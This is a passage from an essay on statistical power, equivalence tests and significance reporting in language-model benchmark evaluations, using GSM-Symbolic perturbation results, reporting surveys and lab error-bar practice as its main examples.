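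The conclusion about phi-2 depends on the definition of reasoning. With the short Python prompt, phi-2 solves 63 percent of the originals and 67 percent of the variants, so it chooses the right operations about equally often in both. On the narrow definition, altering the questions does not impair its reasoning, although it still fails about a third of them. On the broad definition, its reasoning does get worse, but the cause is poor calculation rather than repeating solutions it saw in training.

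## What a non-significant result shows

Długosz and colleagues found no significant change for 12 language models. One of them, Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored 7.1 points lower on the GSM-Symbolic variants (p = 0.078). Its odds ratio was 0.48, with a 95 percent interval from 0.21 to 1.07, so its answers are compatible with a drop of more than three quarters in the odds of a correct answer, with no change, and with a slight rise.

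A measured fall close to zero does not rule out a larger change in either direction. Gemma-7b's score fell by 0.3 points, but the interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.53 to 1.71, or roughly from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 7.

A count of significant results measures how common an effect is only if the tests detect most real effects. Długosz and colleagues write that the perturbation effect is "strikingly less prevalent" than the GSM-Symbolic paper implies, because only eight of 20 language models show it significantly. But if all 20 had the same true fall of 5.3 points, the average in the re-run, each would have only about a 35 percent chance of a significant result, so about seven would be significant. Eight is therefore about what an effect in all 20 models would produce, although larger effects in a few models would produce it too.

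### The smallest detectable effect

The smallest detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would find significant with a given power, usually 80 percent. With the 0.05 threshold, an estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all estimates fall short, so the power is only 50 percent. Power of 80 percent requires another 0.84 standard errors, which gives

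smallest detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE

Miller turns this into a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two language models, A and B:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²(A)/K(A) + σ²(B)/K(B)) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, and ω² measures how much the gap between the two language models' chances of success varies from question to question. The average variance within questions is σ², and K is the number of answers to each question. In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9 and there is no randomness within questions, so detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 969 questions. Because δ is squared, detecting a difference of 1 point would take nine times as many questions.

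A second example has 198 questions and a within-question variance of 1/6 for each language model. The smallest detectable effect is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

Both examples repeat an error in Miller's calculation of the benefit of pairing. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, ω² is 1/12 rather than 1/9. The corrected results are about 727 questions for the first example, and 12.9 and 6.8 points for the second.

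For Meta-Llama-3-8B, the smallest detectable fall can be roughly estimated from the p-value. A p-value of 0.026 corresponds to an estimate 2.23 standard errors from zero, so the standard error of the 7.56-point fall is about 3.4 points. Multiplying that by 2.8 gives about 9.5 points. This is approximate because the p-value comes from a bootstrap of log-odds, but the true figure is probably between 9 and 10. A study of this size would miss a true fall of 5 points about two times in three.

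This calculation uses only the standard error from the result. Calculating the power to detect the observed fall, as if it were the true one, would be circular, because this "observed power" only restates the p-value. A p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of about 50 percent, and Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct's p-value of 0.078 gives 42 percent. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) warns against this practice, known as post-hoc power analysis.

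### A hundred originals answered once

Since software can generate variants for free, it is tempting to make up for low power with more of them. The paired standard error shows why this soon stops working. With m variants per template and a within-template correlation ρ, it is

SE = √( 0.25 × (1 − ρ) × (1 + 1/m) / 100 )

The 1 in the last bracket comes from having a single answer to each original, so adding variants does not reduce it. The table uses the correlation of 0.59 derived from the spread across Meta-Llama-3-8B's 50 test sets.

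| Variants per template | Standard error of the fall | Smallest detectable fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 points | 12.7 points |
| 10 | 3.4 points | 9.4 points |
| 50 | 3.2 points | 9.1 points |
| Unlimited | 3.2 points | 9.0 points |

Going from ten variants to 50 gains 0.3 points, and going from 50 to infinity gains 0.1. (The figure for 50 is slightly below 9.5 because this formula ignores differences in the perturbation effect between templates.)

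Having the model answer each original question many times and averaging the results would remove the randomness in its choice of words. The chance effect of the question's particular names and numbers would remain, because each original is a single question and no more versions of it can be drawn.

More templates would reduce every source of error. Detecting a 3-point fall in Meta-Llama-3-8B would take about 1,000 templates. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 questions, so this is possible in principle, but annotators would have to write and check ten times as many templates as for GSM-Symbolic.

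### Low power before and after 2020

Card and colleagues asked in 2020 whether common test sets in language processing were large enough for the comparisons researchers were making. They estimated the smallest detectable improvement over the best system of the time for tasks in GLUE, a popular collection of language-understanding tests, and compared it with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new record.

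| Task | Questions | Smallest detectable improvement | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases) | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 (whether a film review is positive) | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QQP (whether two questions are duplicates) | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

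On the three smallest test sets, typical improvements were much too small for the test to detect reliably. They predicted that only 46 percent of all the comparisons they collected had power of at least 80 percent. In machine translation, a typical test set of 2,000 sentences had about 75 percent power to detect a difference of one point in BLEU, a score based on overlap with a reference translation. Studies with human raters often had less power. Under typical assumptions, the most common design, with three raters and 100 items, could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale.

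Low power also makes significant effects look too large. This probably happened with the eight falls chosen for the retest with other prompts. If Meta-Llama-3-8B's true fall were 3 points, about 14 percent of studies like this one would find a significant fall, and the significant falls would average more than 8 points.

Even larger benchmarks can be too small to detect the gaps of interest, partly because those gaps have shrunk. Kotawala (2026) examined two public leaderboards in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were too small to detect with 80 percent power. Allowing for clustering by subject raised the count to six, though this figure is uncertain because the test has only 14 subjects. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons fell below 80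 percent power.

Kotawala's criterion is stricter than a significance test because it requires the observed gap to be at least 2.8 standard errors, which is equivalent to a p-value below about 0.005. One gap of 0.46 points on 10,042 questions has a p-value of 0.049 by McNemar's approximation, but the criterion requires about twice as many questions. Of the 20 falls in the GSM-Symbolic re-run, only phi-2's would meet the criterion.

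Kotawala also found an easy mistake that makes a planned study too small. Three of five common formulas and tools return a sample size for each of two separate groups. A user who multiplies that figure by one minus the correlation, to account for pairing, gets about half the correct number. For accuracies of 65 and 60 percent and a correlation of 0.3, this gives 515 questions instead of 1,028.

Real differences are even harder to detect when the outcome is rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the power of eight safety-test suites to detect a halving of the rate of harmful answers from 1 percent. Power ranges from 14.9 percent with 250 prompts to 59.3 percent with 2,100. Some benchmarks now publish the smallest difference they can detect. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical tests, lists an average for each test, such as 0.8 points for PatientInstruct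 and 8.7 for N2C2. Readers can therefore see that a 3-point gap is much stronger evidence of a real difference on PatientInstruct than on N2C2.

### Nineteen falls in the same direction

Several weak results can together provide strong evidence. In the GSM-Symbolic re-run, 19 of 20 models scored lower on the variants, and only Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored higher. Even the 12 models without a significant change fell by 2.7 points on average. The p-value from a sign test is the probability that 20 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 19 to 1, which is 42 in 1,048,576, or about 0.00004.

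The 20 language models' falls in accuracy are not independent, because the models come from four families and nine of them are versions of Google's Gemma. The models also answered the same 100 original questions, so any luck in those questions affects all 20 results. The ICLR post's Wilcoxon tests used seven less closely related models at a time, which reduced the effect of shared families but not of shared questions.

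The consequences depend on how strongly the errors in the 20 falls are correlated because of this shared luck and the family resemblance. The table is calculated assuming that perturbation has no effect and that errors are equally correlated for every pair of language models. The last two columns show results for tests of the average fall of 5.3 points, using a standard error of 3.4 points for each fall.

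| Correlation between errors | p-value of the sign test | Standard error of the average fall | p-value of the average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00004 | 0.8 points | <0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.025 | 1.7 points | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 2.5 points | 0.03 |

With a correlation of 0.5, every number of falls from 0 to 20 is equally likely. Four of those 21 counts (0, 1, 19 and 20) are at least as lopsided as the observed one, so the p-value is 4/21, or 0.19. At this correlation, the 20 language models give about as much information about the average fall as two independent models would. The correlation weakens the test of the average less than it weakens the sign test, because the test of the average also uses the size of the falls.

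We can't determine the correlation from the published figures. Shared luck moves all the falls together, so it doesn't add to the differences between them. Without phi-2, the falls have a standard deviation of 3.3 points, almost the same as their typical standard error. If all 19 language models had the same true fall, this would suggest a correlation near zero, and the common fall would be beyond reasonable doubt. If their true falls varied with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the same figures would suggest a correlation of about 0.5. A common fall seems more likely than not in either case, but the evidence for it is closer in strength to a p-value of 0.01 than to one of 0.00004.

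### A joint test of the common effect

Długosz and colleagues fitted a separate GLMM to each language model, so none of their p-values tests the common effect. A joint GLMM with crossed effects would do so:

logit P(correct) = b0 + (b1 + v(template) + x(language model)) × Variant + u(template) + w(language model) + t(template, language model)

The common perturbation effect is b1. As before, u is the easiness of a template and w is the ability of a language model. The term t allows a language model to be unusually good or bad at a particular template.

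The random slope v(template) accounts for the shared originals. If an original is unusually easy for its template, all 20 language models tend to do better on it than on its variants. With v included, the standard error of b1 reflects 100 templates instead of 2,000 pairings of template and language model. Leaving out v would repeat the sign test's mistake. The other slope, x, lets each language model have its own perturbation effect. *DEPART* includes such a slope, which lets each of its seven language models respond differently to how many pieces its software splits a word into.

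Treating x as random would extend the conclusion to other language models, but four families are too few to estimate how much families differ. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends random effects for questions and prompts and fixed effects for language models, since researchers usually pick language models on purpose. With fixed effects for language models, the result would apply only to these 20. The choice of questions can matter more than the choice of language model. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages sway the judgments of 12 language models, differences between the 63 items accounted for 6.6 percent of the variance and differences between models for 2.6 percent. Most of the rest was variation within those groups.

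The joint GLMM needs all 102,000 individual answers, which the re-run produced, and it may be slow or fail to converge. A simpler test avoids the fitting. For each template, an analyst averages the fall over all 20 language models, then divides the mean of the 100 averages by its standard error. Each average already includes any luck that the language models share on that template, so the analyst doesn't have to guess the correlation. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) similarly recommends comparing results item by item, so that the conclusion rests on the sample of items rather than on a handful of language models. Neither method would separate the effect of memorisation from that of the larger numbers in the variants unless the analysis also included digit load.

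### Showing that an effect is negligible

A researcher who wants to show that altering the questions makes no real difference needs an equivalence test. The researcher first sets a margin, which is the smallest effect that would matter. The usual null hypothesis is that there is no effect, but here the researcher must use the data to reject the hypothesis that the true effect is at least as large as the margin.

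The standard equivalence test is two one-sided tests, or TOST. One checks whether the data rule out a fall as large as the margin, and the other checks whether they rule out a rise that large. Both must be significant at the 0.05 level. This is the same as requiring the whole 90 percent confidence interval to lie within the margin. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each test leaves 5 percent on its own side.

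Gemma-7b is the natural candidate for an equivalence test, with a fall of 0.3 points. Its interval for the odds ratio implies a standard error of about 4 points, so the 90 percent interval for the fall is 0.3 ± 1.645 × 4, or from −6.3 to 6.9 points. This extends well beyond a margin of 3 points, so the test fails. It would succeed only with a margin of about 7 points, which is as large as some of the significant falls in other language models. With 1,500 templates and the same observed fall, the interval would shrink to −1.4 to 2.0 points, within the 3-point margin, and the researcher could call the effect negligible.

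So gemma-7b's result is neither significantly different from zero nor equivalent to zero. A result can also be both. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of reasoning puzzles in English and Korean, uses an equivalence margin of 10 points between the two languages. Four language models show a significant difference of at most 4.8 points, and all four pass the equivalence test.

The conclusion in that example also depends heavily on the margin. *NOLLI* bases its 10-point margin on the tolerance of its difficulty levels, which makes sense for a benchmark that sorts puzzles by difficulty. In GSM-Symbolic, the same margin would be larger than every observed fall except phi-2's. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justifies a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale on the grounds that it is only about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. Researchers should also choose the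 margin before they see the data. *JudgeSense* (2026), which studies how rewording a prompt affects language models that grade text, discloses that it chose its threshold after seeing the first results.

Showing that two models perform equivalently takes a large sample. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates how many questions a researcher needs to show that a compressed language model, stored with less numerical precision to save memory, scores within 2 points of the original. For GSM8K and a typical rate of disagreement between the two versions, Singh's formula gives 1,184. But that sample has a power of only about 60 percent, not the stated 80, because the formula does not account for estimates that can miss the margin on either side. Reaching 80 percent takes about 1,640 questions, more than the 1,319 in the GSM8K test set, and it takes even more if the true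 difference is not exactly zero.

Passing an equivalence test would establish only that the average effect is small. Singh compared two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 GSM8K questions. Their average scores differed by only 0.58 percentage points, but 9.1 percent of the answers changed from right to wrong and 8.5 percent from wrong to right. Gemma-7b shows a similar pattern on GSM-Symbolic. On five of the 100 templates, its score on the original question differs by more than 80 percentage points from its average score on the variants. Because there is only one answer per original, we can't tell whether these five differences are real effects that cancel out in the average or are due to chance.

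## How often evaluations report tests, and why many do not

Most papers that evaluate language models report no significance test, and many give no measure of uncertainty at all. Several studies have counted these omissions. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2018) examined a year of papers from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) covered eleven years of papers on translation. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed well-known benchmarks. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) followed papers on text generation, and *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and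 colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers that introduce new benchmarks.

| Survey | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dror and colleagues | 180 long papers with experiments, ACL 2017 | A check of statistical significance | 35% |
| Marie and colleagues | 769 papers that compare translation systems, 2010–2020 | Any test of a difference between automatic scores | 65% in 2011, the peak, with a sharp fall since 2016 |
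| Reuel and colleagues | 24 benchmarks in common use | Repeated runs, a significance test or an uncertainty estimate | 42% |
| Garces Arias and colleagues | Text-generation preprints, 2022–2024 | A significance test or confidence interval | 32.6% in 2022, 28.0% in 2024 |
| Bean and colleagues | 445 papers with new benchmarks, 2018–2024 | An uncertainty estimate or statistical test | 16.0% |

The shares are hard to compare because the surveys used different rules. Marie and colleagues counted a paper if it tested at least one comparison, and their 65 percent for 2011 is 26 of 40 papers. If a paper didn't mention a test, they counted it as not having one, even if its authors had run one. Of the 63 papers in which Dror and colleagues found a significance check, only 42 named the test. Readers of the other 21 can't tell, for example, whether the test was paired.

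Reuel and colleagues chose popular benchmarks rather than a random sample, and eight of their 24 are not for large general-purpose models. At least two reviewers scored each benchmark on 46 criteria, giving 0 to 15 points for each criterion. A benchmark got 5 points if its developers mentioned a criterion but did not meet it. The average score for reporting statistical significance was 5.62.

Bean and colleagues had 29 specialists answer a fixed list of questions about each paper, including which statistical methods it used to aggregate and compare results. The 16.0 percent, or about 71 papers, includes papers that gave only an uncertainty estimate, so the share that tested a difference may be lower. Two reviewers separately coded a random sample of 46 papers. Their agreement averaged 0.52 across all the questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the true share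 could differ from 16 percent by several points.

Evaluations that rely on human ratings report significance tests no more often. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a survey by van der Lee and colleagues in which 23 percent of the text-generation papers reported a significance analysis and 13 percent stated their hypotheses explicitly.

The evidence for a decline is stronger in translation than in text generation. Even if the text-generation survey were a random sample, a fall from 32.6 to 28.0 percent would be statistically significant only if the survey covered about 765 or more papers in each year.

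### Reporting an interval or testing a difference

The three newer surveys count intervals and tests together, but papers that report one don't necessarily report the other. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) describes a text search of the 194 papers accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2017. Eleven contained the phrase "confidence interval", eleven contained a term such as "p-value" or "t-test", and none contained both.

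A perturbation study can report an interval for every score without showing whether the difference between two scores is significant. Meta-Llama-3-8B scores significantly lower on the variants than on the originals (p = 0.026). Its 95 percent interval is 45 to 65 percent on the originals and, allowing for clustering, about 40 to 54 percent on the variants. Many readers would take the overlap of about nine points to mean that there is no demonstrable difference. The fall is significant because the originals and variants share their templates, which the two separate intervals don't take into account.

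A paper can also include a test that doesn't support its claim. Mirzadeh and colleagues published standard deviations for their variant scores and a t-test in an appendix, so GSM-Symbolic would count as a paper with a test under a rule like the one Marie and colleagues used. But the t-test doesn't account for chance variation in the original score. Dror and colleagues concluded that significance testing is "often ignored or misused", and the percentages in the table measure only how often it is ignored.

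### Why authors leave tests out

The surveys coded papers and didn't ask authors for their reasons, so most of the evidence about causes is indirect.

Tables in machine-learning papers usually print the highest score in bold, whatever its margin. The slides by Dror and colleagues describe the customary procedure as taking a new algorithm, the current best one, a data set and a measure, and checking whether the new score is higher. There is good evidence that papers judge differences by their size. Marie and colleagues found that translation papers mainly did so, and that most described differences as "small", "large" or "significant", the last not necessarily in the statistical sense. Bold type may itself discourage testing, but that is a guess. It also can't fully explain missing tests in perturbation studies, which compare a model with itself and have no winner to print in bold.

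Repeated runs cost money, and this has limited some studies. Długosz and colleagues left out OpenAI's models partly for economic reasons. Bean and colleagues acknowledge in their checklist for benchmark developers that confidence intervals may be "prohibitively expensive".

Some confidence intervals require new answers from the model, but a standard error across questions uses the answers that researchers already have. Mirzadeh and colleagues had 5,100 answers from each model on the standard questions, and a paired test on them takes a fraction of a second. Refitting a mixed model 2,000 times takes longer but also requires no new answers from the language model. Marie and colleagues call significance testing one of the most cost-effective ways to check a difference between two scores.

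Some researchers may skip significance tests because they set the temperature to zero and believe that this removes the noise. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 ICLR blog post, observes that evaluation pipelines often treat language models as deterministic. That supports part of this explanation, but nobody has shown that the belief leads researchers to skip tests.

The belief is wrong in any case. Outputs still vary at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider groups requests into batches, according to *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science that nine countries and the European Union issued in July 2026. Even perfectly repeatable answers would still leave the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

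Researchers often publish only average scores, and this is the obstacle to testing with the clearest evidence. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40 percent of the translation papers compared their own scores with scores copied from earlier papers. Researchers can't run a paired test against a copied score without the outputs behind it. Rerunning the evaluation is often difficult too. Of the 24 benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues assessed, 17 had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the published results, and four had a script that reproduced only some of the results.

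Without per-item results from GSM-Symbolic, the first re-analysis couldn't use a paired test, and the second had to run 20 models again. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Burnell and colleagues urged researchers to publish the result for every test item, partly because averages hide where a system fails. These results take little space to store, since 5,100 right-or-wrong results fit in less than a kilobyte. But missing results explain only why other people can't test a claim, not why the original authors, who have the data, don't test it themselves.

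**Reviewing.** NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has had a checklist for authors since 2021, with a question on whether the paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. Authors may answer no if they give a reason, and one example in the instructions is that this would take too much computation. Reviewers may rarely insist on the information, but this is conjecture, since the surveys don't measure it.

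Anecdotal evidence suggests that reviewers can change what authors report. One reviewer of a 2017 ACL submission was "rather suspicious" because the authors had left out BLEU, the usual translation score. Długosz and colleagues adopted their bootstrap after reviewers asked for additional checks. If reviewers asked for standard errors as routinely as they ask for familiar scores, authors would probably report them.

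Lack of training may be one reason evaluations omit significance tests. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (Sadeqi Azer, Khashabi and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 55 researchers in language processing. Of these, 86 percent said they were at least fairly confident that they could interpret a p-value, but only a small share correctly answered a basic question about one.

Even the paper's example contains an error. It compares two systems that score 72.4 and 68.9 percent on 2,376 questions, and gives 1.4 to 5.7 points as the 95 percent interval for the difference. The textbook formula for independent scores gives that range as the 90 percent interval, and about 0.9 to 6.1 points as the 95 percent interval. The conclusion that the first system is better still holds, but the mistake shows how easily people confuse one-sided and two-sided methods.

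Even fewer researchers probably know how to fit a mixed model, although the survey evidence is about p-values. Failed fits can deter those who try. But lack of training in mixed models is a poor excuse for omitting a test from a perturbation study with one original per template. In the GSM-Symbolic re-run, a paired comparison that needs only subtraction and a standard deviation gave almost the same results as the GLMM.

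Free software isn't enough to get researchers to report tests either. Machine translation researchers could run a paired bootstrap with Moses, a widely used toolkit, years before 2016, but their use of tests still fell. The fall began around the time the field moved to neural systems, which people built with other tools. Many researchers may therefore have lost a test that had come with their software, but the timing is the only evidence for this.

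### The case against requiring tests

Some critics of current practice would not want more significance tests. In *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2019), McShane, Gal and colleagues argue against sorting results by whether a p-value falls below a threshold. They would treat the p-value as a continuous measure and weigh it alongside the quality of the data, the plausibility of the mechanism and earlier evidence. They also note that an effect of exactly zero is rarely plausible in the fields they discuss.

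Both points apply to perturbation studies. In the GSM-Symbolic re-run, two bootstrap p-values of about 0.050 fall on opposite sides of the threshold. An effect of exactly zero is also implausible there, because the variants contain larger numbers, which should make at least some of them slightly harder. With enough templates, almost every model would show a significant change, even if the change were very small. The number of models with a significant change would then depend more on the size of the benchmark than on the models.

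Evaluations should report the size of the fall with an uncertainty interval. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues recommend deciding first which claim the study should support. If differences of less than one point don't matter, for instance, the analyst can calculate the probability that the true difference is larger than one point. Evaluations that leave out the statistics still apply a threshold, usually zero, so any fall counts. By that rule, 19 of the 20 models in the re-run got worse.

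Critics can also object that a significant result is worthless if the measurement is poor. Marie and colleagues give an example from a 2020 translation competition. In Japanese to English, the NiuTrans system beat Tohoku-AIP-NTT by 1.1 BLEU points, a statistically significant lead. Tohoku-AIP-NTT was very slightly ahead under chrF, a score based on matching sequences of characters, and human judges ranked it first. The BLEU scores did differ, but the higher score went to the wrong system. Similarly, a significant fall in scores in a perturbation study can come from badly formatted answers, so researchers need to check the scoring as well as the p-value.

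A related objection is that significance tests assume random sampling, while benchmark developers usually choose their questions in other ways. In the survey by Bean and colleagues, only 17.1 percent of benchmarks used any random sampling, and 27.0 percent relied at least partly on easily available data. The objection weakens general claims about ability more than claims about GSM8K, because Mirzadeh and colleagues drew their questions from GSM8K at random.

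#### Shared benchmarks and stable rankings

Machine-learning researchers defend current practice on different grounds. Benjamin Recht and Moritz Hardt have argued, in different ways, that the field made rapid progress with few formal tests because researchers all work on the same public data and can rerun one another's methods. On this view, models' ranking matters more than their exact scores, and that ranking is fairly stable.

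The best-known evidence comes from image recognition. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, so people who had used the old test set to choose between two models had mostly picked the better one.

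This argument doesn't apply to perturbation studies, which measure how much a model's accuracy drops when the questions are altered. The ranking of models can stay the same whether every model falls by two points or by 20. In the ImageNet result, for example, the models kept their order while their accuracy dropped substantially.

When researchers compare two models on the same questions, much of the luck in which questions were chosen affects both models and cancels. It doesn't cancel when they compare scores on the originals with scores on the variants, so an unusually easy or hard set of 100 originals tends to distort every model's fall in the same direction.

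Model rankings can also change when the benchmark questions are altered. In the GSM-Symbolic re-run, phi-2 led Meta-Llama-3-8B by 5.0 points on the original questions but trailed it by 7.7 on the variants. Shared benchmarks haven't reliably filtered out chance findings either. Vaugrante and colleagues (2024), whom Długosz and colleagues cite, re-evaluated several advanced prompting techniques and found that most did not differ significantly from the simpler methods they were meant to improve on.

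#### Effects too large to need a test

Many researchers would say that a very large effect needs no test, and sometimes they are right. With 100 original questions, the standard error of a fall in accuracy is at most about 7 points, even if the variants of each question are completely correlated and the calculation ignores pairing. Phi-2's fall of 20 points is almost three times that. The drops of 30 points or more in the NoOp experiment, where Mirzadeh and colleagues added a supposedly irrelevant clause, are also far larger than chance would explain. In such cases a p-value adds little, and finding the cause is more useful.

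But judging whether an effect is large in this sense requires calculating its standard error. Marie and colleagues show that size alone can mislead. They replaced one sentence in a Japanese-to-English system's output with a single token repeated 10,000 times. The system's BLEU score fell from 25.5 to 18.7, but the drop was not significant because about 37 percent of the bootstrap resamples left out the altered sentence.

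Accuracy is less fragile than BLEU because one question in a 100-question test can change it by only one point. But accuracy can change more when questions are clustered. In a test built from ten templates, a single template can change the score by ten points.

Apart from phi-2's, the falls in the GSM-Symbolic re-run are small enough that the choice of test often decides whether they count as significant.

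A large effect can also come from a simple mistake, which probably explains Gemma-7B's published drop of 24.4 points. Readers could not have detected an error from the size of the drop or its p-value, but anyone could have checked the total if the item-level results had been published.

### Guidance and practice in 2026

NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations, recommends reporting uncertainty. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, describes the draft's main points. The draft's section on statistical analysis separates randomness in a model's answers from variation between test items. The draft also suggests that evaluators consider publishing item-level results along with averages, and warns that the statistical analysis may leave out the effects of prompt format and other conditions.

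The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further. They tested 14 models as agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), usually with five runs per task, and found that agents often handled technical faults well but failed when someone reworded an instruction. They recommend that evaluators routinely vary the wording of tasks and report how much performance changes. If NIST adopted this, evaluation reports would routinely include these changes, called perturbation effects, and each would need its own standard error.

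The International Network's guide is for outside evaluators who run existing tests. It recommends standard errors, confidence intervals or Bayesian intervals for results, several trials per question and, where possible, a power analysis to choose the number of questions. It also describes preregistration, in which researchers fix their approach before collecting data, as best practice. However, the guide does not cover how to interpret results, which is a step that perturbation studies depend on.

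One of its recommendations could weaken small studies. Evaluators who adjust their prompts should do so on separate questions from those used for the final results, to avoid tuning the prompt to the test. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final evaluation. With 100 templates, that would leave 20 to 30 for the final evaluation. At 25 templates, the standard error is twice as large as at 100, and the smallest detectable fall for Meta-Llama-3-8B rises from about 9.5 points to about 19. The guide says that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions usually matters more. Researchers with few templates would do better to tune their prompts on other GSM8K questions and keep every template for the final test.

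Inspect, the evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness can both automatically report a standard error next to a score. Unless the user specifies the clusters, they generally calculate it as if the questions were independent. For Meta-Llama-3-8B's score on the 5,000 variants, that would give a standard error of 0.7 points instead of about 3.6. An evaluator who wants to compare originals with variants still has to match them by template and analyse the differences.

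#### Error bars from the laboratories

AI companies now put error bars on their charts more often, but the bars are easy to misread. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo found that the bars in recent examples usually extend one standard error in each direction. Such a bar covers the true value only about 68 percent of the time, and a 95 percent interval is roughly twice as wide. Google DeepMind used one-standard-error bars when reporting a mathematics system's accuracy. Scale AI, which runs public leaderboards, printed a margin after each average without explaining it. The research group Epoch AI labelled its bars as standard errors in only some views of its data.

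Readers who compare scores by eye need to know whether the error bars show standard errors or 95 percent intervals, but this label is often missing. Suppose two independent scores have equal standard errors, and their bars just touch. If the bars show one standard error each way, the scores are two standard errors apart. The standard error of the difference is √2 times as large as that of one score, so z is 1.41 and the p-value is about 0.16, which is weak evidence of a difference. If the bars show 95 percent intervals, the p-value is about 0.006, which is strong evidence.

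Anthropic described the error bars on one set of results as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Arawjo notes that this doesn't specify whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. The phrase suggests that the bootstrap resampled a model's attempts at each problem but kept the set of problems fixed. In that case, the bars would show uncertainty about benchmark accuracy rather than generalized accuracy.

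Arawjo found only one report with clearly labelled 95 percent intervals. It came from METR, an independent evaluator, and covered the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Its error bars were almost too faint to see, and readers had to move the cursor over a point to see its interval.

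## What this means for published claims about reasoning

Readers can usually do a rough check on a claim about reasoning using only the scores and the number of questions, even when the paper reports no significance test. Some well-known claims about models' weaknesses and progress pass this check easily, while others depend on a handful of questions.

### New versions of competition problems

*Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) collects 522 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates in North America, and uses programs to generate new versions of 100 of them. For 63 of these, the programs change only the variable names and the phrasing, so the answer stays the same. For the other 37, they also change the constants. Each language model answered five sets of variations, along with the matching originals.

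OpenAI's o1-preview, the best of the 21 models, fell from 51 percent on the originals to 43 percent on the variations. The abstract gives a fall of 19.6 points, which doesn't match the results table. Eighteen models scored lower on the variations, two scored the same and one scored higher.

Gulati and colleagues call a drop in score significant if the 95 percent intervals for the two scores don't overlap. They compute the intervals from the five runs, so the intervals reflect random variation in the answers and in the new names and constants. The intervals leave out random variation in the original constants, because every run uses the same original problems. The GSM-Symbolic t-test had the same flaw.

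If answers to the same problem are as closely correlated as in GSM-Symbolic (0.59), the paired standard error of o1-preview's fall is about 3.5 points and the p-value is about 0.02, which would not be significant after correcting for 21 models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama's fall from 19 to 7 percent is more than four standard errors, so it would still be significant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell one point, from 28 to 27 percent. The results therefore support a real fall for some of the models, but not the paper's claim of a real fall for nearly all of them.

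The most useful experiment in the paper fine-tuned a model to imitate contamination. The model's score rose from 23 to 80 percent on the original problems and from 12 to 33 percent on the variations, so the gap grew from 11 points to 47. The variations clearly expose memorisation when it is present. They would expose it better if the paper separated the two types of variation, because a model that recalls the original answer is still right on the 63 versions with new variable names but wrong on the 37 with new constants.

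In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each. The original method still solves the "simple" version, while the "hard" version looks almost the same as the original but needs a different, more difficult method. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3 percent on the originals, 95.0 percent on the simple versions and 78.5 percent on the hard ones.

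The main text calls the drops in score on the hard versions significant without reporting a test. o1-mini answered 44 fewer questions correctly on the hard versions than on the originals. That difference is more than five standard errors even by the unpaired formula, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the annotators set out to write harder problems, and a good student would also score lower on them.

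The evidence for memorisation comes from reading the wrong answers. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by hand and estimated that 40 percent of o1-mini's errors came from applying the old method or answering the old question. With 20 errors, the 95 percent Wilson interval for that estimate runs from 22 to 61 percent.

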